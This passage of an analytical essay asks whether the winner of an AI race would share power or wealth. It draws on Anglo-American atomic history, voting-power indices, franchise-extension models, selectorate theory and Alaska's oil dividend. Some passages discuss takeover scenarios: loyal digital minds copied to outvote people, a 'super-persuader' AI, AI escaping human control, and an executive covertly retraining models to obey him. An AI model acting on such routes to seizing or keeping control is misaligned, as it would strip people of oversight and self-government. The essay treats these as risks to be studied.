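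This happened partly because Congress hadn't made the promise. Roosevelt and Churchill had kept their agreements secret, and most of the lawmakers who voted for the Act didn't know about them. American officials couldn't find their copy of the Hyde Park note, which someone had apparently misfiled among naval papers. But Truman knew about the wartime promises before he signed the Act, and he had already refused Britain's request for help building its own atomic plants.

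Fear also mattered, though hardly anyone expected Britain to attack the United States. Many Americans wanted to keep their monopoly, and they worried that secrets Britain held would reach the Soviet Union. Early in 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviets during the war. The winner of the AI race might similarly trust the people it had promised to share with but still refuse to give them model weights, because a thief could copy the weights and pass them to someone the winner feared.

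Britain still had some bargaining power because it shared control over the supply of uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the American bomb programme badly needed. In January 1948, Britain agreed to let the United States have most of the ore for the next two years and gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. In return, Britain got information on a limited list of topics. Talks on a fuller partnership collapsed in 1950, after another British physicist, Klaus Fuchs, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

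Meanwhile the British government had decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and it tested one in 1952. By the end of 1957 Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union had alarmed Americans by launching the first satellite. In July 1958 Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed an agreement the next day.

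Britain therefore regained the partnership after showing it could manage without American help, and when the United States had a stronger reason to want a capable ally. The 1958 change is better evidence that a useful partner can win concessions than that promises are kept. It depended on Britain being free to build its own weapons for more than a decade, and an AI winner could prevent anyone to whom it had broken its promise from doing the same.

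## Can control be given away as wealth can?

If an economy grows a million-fold, everyone in it can become far richer, including the people who gave money away. But there is still only one final say over whether to go to war. A winner that hands it over no longer has it, so abundance can't shrink this part of *K*.

### Nine votes that change nothing

Suppose 100 votes decide every question, a proposal needs 51 to pass, and everyone except the winner votes as one bloc. The winner starts with 60 votes and gives some away. The Shapley-Shubik index, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures how much power the winner has left. Imagine the voters backing a proposal one at a time. The voter who brings the total to at least 51 is pivotal, and a voter's index is the share of all orders in which that voter is pivotal.

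Here the winner and the bloc are the only voters, so they can vote in only two orders. With 60 votes, the winner is pivotal in both. If it goes first, it passes the proposal alone, and if the bloc goes first, the bloc's 40 votes aren't enough without the winner's. The winner's index is therefore 1, as it is with 51 votes. With 50 votes each, whichever side goes second is pivotal, so each has an index of one half and can block the other. With 49 votes, the winner's index is zero, because the bloc can pass any proposal alone.

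Someone who shares influence gives up nothing until the recipients have enough of it to change a decision, and then the giver loses control of that decision entirely. Money is different, because someone who gives away 11 of 60 gold bars still has 49 to spend, and the recipients have 11.

The drop is so sudden because the other voters always act as a bloc. The table compares this bloc with a public in which a different person holds each of the other votes.

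| Winner's votes out of 100 | Winner's index if the others vote as a bloc | Winner's index if the others vote separately |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 51 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 49 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.33 |

A winner that faced a divided public could give up its majority and still get its way most of the time. That would make a promise to give up the majority easier to keep, but the recipients would gain little from it until they organised.

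The index also treats the winner as a single voter. If its 60 votes belong to 60 directors who sometimes disagree, the other 40 voters need only 11 of them to form a majority, so a minority can have real influence. Anthropic's co-founders, with 50.1% of the voting power over certain matters, will decide those matters only while they vote together.

A winner could also give up sole control of some questions and keep it over others. It might let an elected assembly veto any new kind of AI system, or build weapons that fire only when two separate authorities agree. On those questions, each side could block the other but not overrule it, as if each held half the votes.

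### Power over one's own life

Many people may not want the final say over anything beyond their own affairs. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most of us would rather have certain power over our own life than a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, so the preference implies that power, like money, has quickly diminishing returns for most people. Bostrom and colleagues therefore favour guaranteeing everyone a decent degree of control over their own lives, for instance through inalienable rights. They point out that almost every country has ratified the main human rights treaties, although China hasn't ratified the one on civil and political rights and the United States hasn't ratified the one on economic and social rights.

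A winner can grant this kind of autonomy to everyone. One person's freedom to choose a religion, a job or a spouse takes nothing from anybody else's, and abundance would give people more to choose from. If autonomy is all that most people want, a winner could satisfy nearly everyone and still keep the final say.

Control over common decisions, armed force and the AI systems themselves is different. Two neighbours can follow different religions, but they can't each decide whether machines should take Mercury apart to build solar panels. Autonomy also depends on who controls these things, because someone who lives as she pleases can continue only while whoever commands the machines leaves her alone. Even if she has no wish to run other people's lives, she might want a vote to protect her own. The choice between one life and ten leaves this out, because it assumes that a person with power over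 one life will certainly keep it.

A winner with ordinary tastes might not want to run other people's lives. It could then sincerely promise them autonomy and easily keep that promise. But it would still have reasons to hold on to its weapons and AI systems, including fear of what others might do with them.

A winner that can predict what people want can still ignore it, and people without votes have no way to make it listen. The winner might also argue that people no longer need a vote. Bostrom and colleagues list three reasons for letting people take part in politics: they know things that governments don't, their interests are more likely to count, and taking part may be good in itself. A superintelligence could weaken the first two by knowing more than the voters and predicting what they want. People might even come to think it "quaint and perverse" to take part if they only made things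 worse.

### How a winner could get the votes back

Even if the winner handed over a real majority, it might recover control without breaking any rule. Bostrom and colleagues consider what would happen if digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, could vote. These minds could copy themselves, and the copies would probably vote the same way. If ten billion people had one vote each, a winner that could run eleven billion copies of a loyal digital mind would outvote them all. Abundance would make this easier, because a richer winner could run more copies.

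A democracy could refuse to give digital minds equal votes, which would be unjust if they were like us in every way that matters. It could limit how many new minds anyone may create. Or it could accept that votes go to whoever can pay for the most copies. Bostrom and colleagues mention a version of the first option where a voter who makes a copy has to split her vote with it, so that copying gains her no voting power. Somebody would have to enforce these rules on computers that the winner owned.

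The winner could also change the voters' minds. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI system that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. People could then vote freely, in secret, and still give the winner the result it wanted. As a defence, they suggest that people's consent might count only if they had an AI adviser of their own, though it is doubtful that an adviser built by the winner would help.

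### Why elites gave away the vote

Powerful people have sometimes shared control on purpose. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that European elites shared control in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries because the poor didn't believe their promises to share money.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor can overthrow it only in occasional years, such as after a lost war or during a slump. In those years the elite can tax itself and give the money to the poor, or it can give them the vote. If it only pays, it will stop when the danger passes, whereas the vote lets the poor set the taxes themselves in every later year.

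Suppose that four-fifths of the people are poor and earn 1 a year each, while the rich earn 16 each. Taxing half of all income and sharing the revenue equally would raise a poor person's income to 2.5. A revolution would destroy three-fifths of the economy, but the poor would take the rest, which comes to 2 a year each. Suppose also that people care 10% less about each year's income than about the previous year's.

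If the poor can threaten revolution in only one year out of ten, they know the payments will usually be missing. Looking ahead from a year of unrest, a promise to share whenever they are dangerous is worth about as much to them as a steady 1.3 a year. They would do better by revolting, so the elite has to offer the vote, which is worth 2.5. If they can threaten revolution in eight years out of ten, the same promise is worth about 2.2 a year, and the elite can keep its power by paying. **The poor get the vote when their strength is temporary, because only then do they need something that outlasts it.**

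Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why elites extended the vote earlier in Britain and France, where socialists and unions were weaker, than in Germany. Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe and a strong labour movement, yet its rulers responded by creating a welfare state, and full democracy came only after defeat in the First World War. Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected the formal result behind the cut-off between paying and giving votes, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. But Paul Castañeda Dower and colleagues found a similar pattern in Russia in the 1860s, where peasants received fewer seats on new local councils in districts where they had rebelled more often.

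The British politicians who passed the reforms were often frank about their motives. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 Reform Act, opposed universal suffrage and said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". After his reform, only 813,000 people could vote, and about 23 million still could not. In 1867, after an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park, Parliament enlarged the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product that year to about 19% in 1927, though the First World War caused some of the increase. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

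In a later book, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) stress that political institutions determine both who gets what today and who will have power in the future, the latter being what the poor wanted to know.

### Does the argument survive without a threat?

In the model, the elite neither taxes itself nor gives anyone the vote in any year when the poor can't revolt. If robot soldiers meant that a revolution against an AI winner could never succeed, the model implies that the winner would never do either.

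The model also assumes that the poor cannot lose the vote once they have it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that excluding people becomes harder after they have formed parties, though they accept that coups happen. France gave all men the vote in 1848, but the government took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in 1851. A winner with overwhelming force could cancel votes as easily as payments. Power-sharing would protect people only if it began during the race, while others still had some strength, and prevented anyone from gaining overwhelming force later.

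Scholars disagree about whether fear was the main cause of democracy. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman studied countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict between rich and poor in only a little over half of them. Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that the push usually comes from newly rich people who want protection against the state, not from poor people who want its money. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* argues that British and Prussian elites could sometimes avoid democratisation by making temporary concessions on trade. But Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found evidence that fear mattered in England, where constituencies close to recent riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831.

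Women's suffrage in Britain is the most encouraging exception for the case of an AI winner, and Acemoglu and Robinson concede it. British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and planted bombs, but they never came close to starting a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson think women got the vote mostly because people's values had changed. An all-male Parliament began extending the vote to women in 1918, and by 1928 women were a majority of the electorate. So people can share power with those they have little reason to fear.

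But giving women the vote was easier for men than it appears, because men and women didn't vote as opposing blocs, so most men lost few decisions they would otherwise have won. Acemoglu and Robinson add that votes for women moved little money from rich to poor. By contrast, an AI winner that gave ten billion people control over its machines could expect to lose decisions it cared about.

### Why a ruler can't sell its power

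If people would gain more from having control than the winner would lose by giving it up, the two sides should be able to make a deal. More generally, according to the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, people who can bargain easily and rely on their contracts will find an arrangement that wastes nothing, whoever starts with the rights. In a 2003 article, Daron Acemoglu asked why such bargaining so often fails in politics.

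Suppose a king's monopolies hold his country's output down to 50 a year, of which he takes 20. If he gave up power, output would rise to 100. His subjects could then pay him a pension of 40 and keep 60, doubling both his income and theirs. But once the king is an ordinary citizen, he can't make them pay. If he keeps his power and merely promises to behave, he can take whatever they build. A court could enforce either bargain only if it were stronger than whoever holds power, and then the king wouldn't have been supreme in the first place.

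An AI winner that wanted only safety and luxury would face the king's problem. It might gladly hand control to the public in return for a comfortable life, but it would have to trust the public to keep providing that life. It would then be relying on the abundance argument itself, that the public would keep sharing because it would be so rich that sharing would cost it almost nothing. If the winner thought this argument too weak to stake its own future on, other people would have good reason to think so too.

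*The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) tested this theory in the laboratory by varying how far players could commit themselves, including in games where they had to transfer political power to do it. Better ways to commit led to better outcomes, as the theory predicts. Players cooperated more than the model predicts when commitment was weak, perhaps for the same reasons that people in Santa Barbara kept their promises, and less when it was strong. Only large improvements in their ability to commit affected their total earnings. If that holds outside the laboratory, a developer may achieve very little by adding one independent director to its board.

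### What rulers owe to the people they need

Selectorate theory explains why some governments share more than others. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing a leader, and the winning coalition is the part whose support the leader needs. The coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few generals in a military dictatorship.

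The size of a leader's coalition affects how the leader spends money. Suppose a leader has 1,000 units and can either divide them among the coalition or build a clean water system worth 10 units to each person in the country. In a coalition of 20, each supporter would get 50 units, so they will prefer the cash. In a coalition of 500, each would get only 2, so they will prefer the water. Everyone else then gets clean water too, but only because the coalition has more than 100 members.

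Supporters in a small coalition also have little bargaining power if many others could replace them. They stay loyal because the next leader might leave them out of the coalition, so the current leader can pay them less and keep more.

The winner of the AI race might eventually need no coalition of supporters. Citing a later book by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of elites or the public. Its members could then take a larger share of national output and control people's behaviour more closely. In the early years a winning company would still need its engineers and guards, but selectorate theory predicts that it would reward them rather than the public.

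A ruler who owes nobody anything may still give. Under the theory, leaders are free to spend whatever they don't need to stay in power. For a winner that would be almost everything, so sharing would again depend on its epsilon-magnanimity.

Leopold II, the king of the Belgians, illustrates how much the coalition can matter. In Belgium, where he had to work with an elected parliament, his reign brought limits on child labour and votes for all adult men. In the Congo, which he ruled as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908, he answered to almost nobody. His agents forced people to gather rubber, took hostages and killed on an enormous scale. The comparison is imperfect, because Belgian ministers and strikers deserve most of the credit for the reforms, and racism helped Leopold's agents justify what they did. Leopold also needed Congolese labour to get rich, whereas an AI winner would have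 machines, so it would have less reason to exploit people but no more reason to help them.

Japan's samurai show what can happen when a government no longer needs people it has promised to support. They had received hereditary stipends in return for military service. After 1868 a new government took over the payments, and in 1873 it began conscripting ordinary men. In 1876 it made the samurai exchange their stipends for bonds that gave most of them a much smaller income. Some rebelled in 1877, and the conscripts defeated them. One reason for ending the stipends was that they took about a third of the government's revenue, which would not apply to a winner with resources to spare. But the samurai could still fight in 1876, which probably helps explain why they got bonds instead of nothing.

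The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than the stories. Large coalitions are mostly found in democracies, so it is hard to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of democracy's other features. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that The Logic of Political Survival had used a faulty method to separate them, and that many of its results didn't survive the correction. Critics and defenders can agree that democracies usually provide more for their people than dictatorships do, but the reason may not be the number of supporters a leader needs.

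### A promise that someone can repeal

A winner that promises an annual income has to decide every year whether to keep paying it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that it repeals the promise for good. The promise then has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving a century, and an even chance of being repealed within 69 years. Only about one such promise in 23,000 would last a thousand years, a period worth considering if advanced medicine lets people live that long.

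Growth improves these odds only if the motive for repeal is to save money. A winner might also repeal the promise because of a quarrel, a new ideology or a change of leadership. If a new leader took over every ten years and each had a one in ten chance of ending the payments, about 35% of promises would survive a century. In Vanberg's experiment, students felt little obligation to keep promises that somebody else had made, which gives some reason to worry about successors. A leader who lived for a thousand years would remove that danger, but everyone else would then depend on one person never changing their mind.

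The constant 1% annual risk is too pessimistic in one respect. Suppose half of all winners would never repeal the promise and the other half have a 2% chance of doing so each year. The average risk in the first year is still 1%, but about 57% of promises would now last a century. Each year of payment would be evidence that the winner is reliable, though weak evidence at first, since most unreliable winners would also pay for the first few decades.

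People who live on income from the winner may keep quiet about the winner's faults, even if it never withdraws its promise to share or threatens to. They would be less vulnerable if they owned something that produced an income without the winner's continuing consent.

### Alaska's oil dividend

For more than three decades, Alaskans seemed to have something close to this. In 1976 the state's voters approved a constitutional amendment that put at least a quarter of certain oil revenues into a permanent fund. The legislature created a yearly dividend in 1980, and from 1982 every eligible resident received an equal payment, set by a formula in state law.

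Alaska faced a budget deficit of several billion dollars in 2016 after oil prices fell. The legislature approved a transfer of about $1.362 billion for the dividend under the usual formula. Governor Bill Walker vetoed all but $695.65 million of it, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). Each resident got $1,022, about half what they had expected. Legislators met that July but didn't vote to override him.

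The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called withholding part of the dividend "by far" his most difficult decision as governor, and said he had to do it so that there would be dividends in future. He could have paid the full dividend that year. The $666 million he withheld was a little over 1% of the fund, which held more than $50 billion, and Alaska had no state income tax. But he and many legislators doubted that the state could keep paying for both its services and the full dividend, and raising taxes was unpopular.

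Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue in advance for a particular purpose, but the 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski argued that these words, combined with the dividend law, created an exception. The state would then have to pay the dividend automatically, and the governor would have nothing to veto. The judges rejected this argument, citing the constitution's plain meaning and the intentions of those who wrote and approved the amendment, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017). The Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017) reports that a lower court had also upheld the cut, but on different grounds.

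The ruling made the legislature's use of the fund's income subject to "normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes", as quoted in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*. The article also reports the complaint that the governor and the legislature can now ignore a law requiring the state to pay. The payment had depended on politicians making the same decision every year, though people had taken it for an entitlement.

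Alaska's constitution does bar the state from spending the fund's principal unless voters amend it. Alaskans bound their politicians where they put the rule in a document that politicians couldn't change alone. The winner of the AI race would not be subject to any such document.

After the cut, Alaskans could still respond in ways that the winner's beneficiaries could not. In 2018 they elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend. Legislators have mostly paid less than the old formula would give, but the state paid a dividend every year from 1982 to 2025. Votes seem to have protected the dividend's existence better than its size, though nobody knows how long it would have lasted if Alaskans couldn't vote.

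### Would ownership survive the transition?

Shares and land look safer than an annual payment because the recipients own them. But according to one argument, property rights probably won't survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. Ownership is an entry in a government's records, and it means something because the government will use force to uphold it. The Aztecs had a great deal of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. A chief executive whose AI systems obeyed only him wouldn't resign just because the board had the legal right to dismiss him.

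A winner might not need to seize anything, because a clever enough system could persuade people to sign their property away. Having several powerful AI systems with reasons to respect one another's property wouldn't help much either. They could do so without respecting people's property, just as people respect one another's property but don't recognise a dog's claim to the trees it has marked.

Scott Alexander has replied that this is only one possibility. He agrees that nobody's shares would matter if AI systems escaped human control. But if they stay under control, he thinks they will probably keep following the published rules that companies now train them on, which require them to obey the law. An executive who wanted to make them obey him instead would have to replace his safety staff with people who were both loyal and highly competent. He would have to alter every important model,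 probably over several months, without anyone alerting the government. His company would also need a lead so large that no other company or country could stop him. Alexander thinks any such takeover would more likely need the help of officials and business leaders, many of whom would already be rich and so have reason to keep money and property much as they are.

His critics answer that a whole company, or a small group of its leaders, could turn on everyone else without having to buy many people's support. Stalin took control of the Soviet Union largely by putting loyal people in key posts. Alexander points out that people at OpenAI have been much less obedient, since several of its safety researchers have quit, criticised Sam Altman and started competing companies.

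Alexander's reply is a fairly good reason to think that nobody will become powerful enough to ignore all property, but it is less useful for judging a winner that already has. If that winner is a group, its members may still want property rights to protect them from one another, and they could find it simplest to apply the same rules to everybody. But they could also keep the rules and transfer the property to new owners. William the Conqueror claimed to be the lawful heir to the English throne and kept much of the existing law when he took the country in 1066. Twenty years later, his officials' survey of landholding showed that only about a twentieth of the land still belonged to the English.
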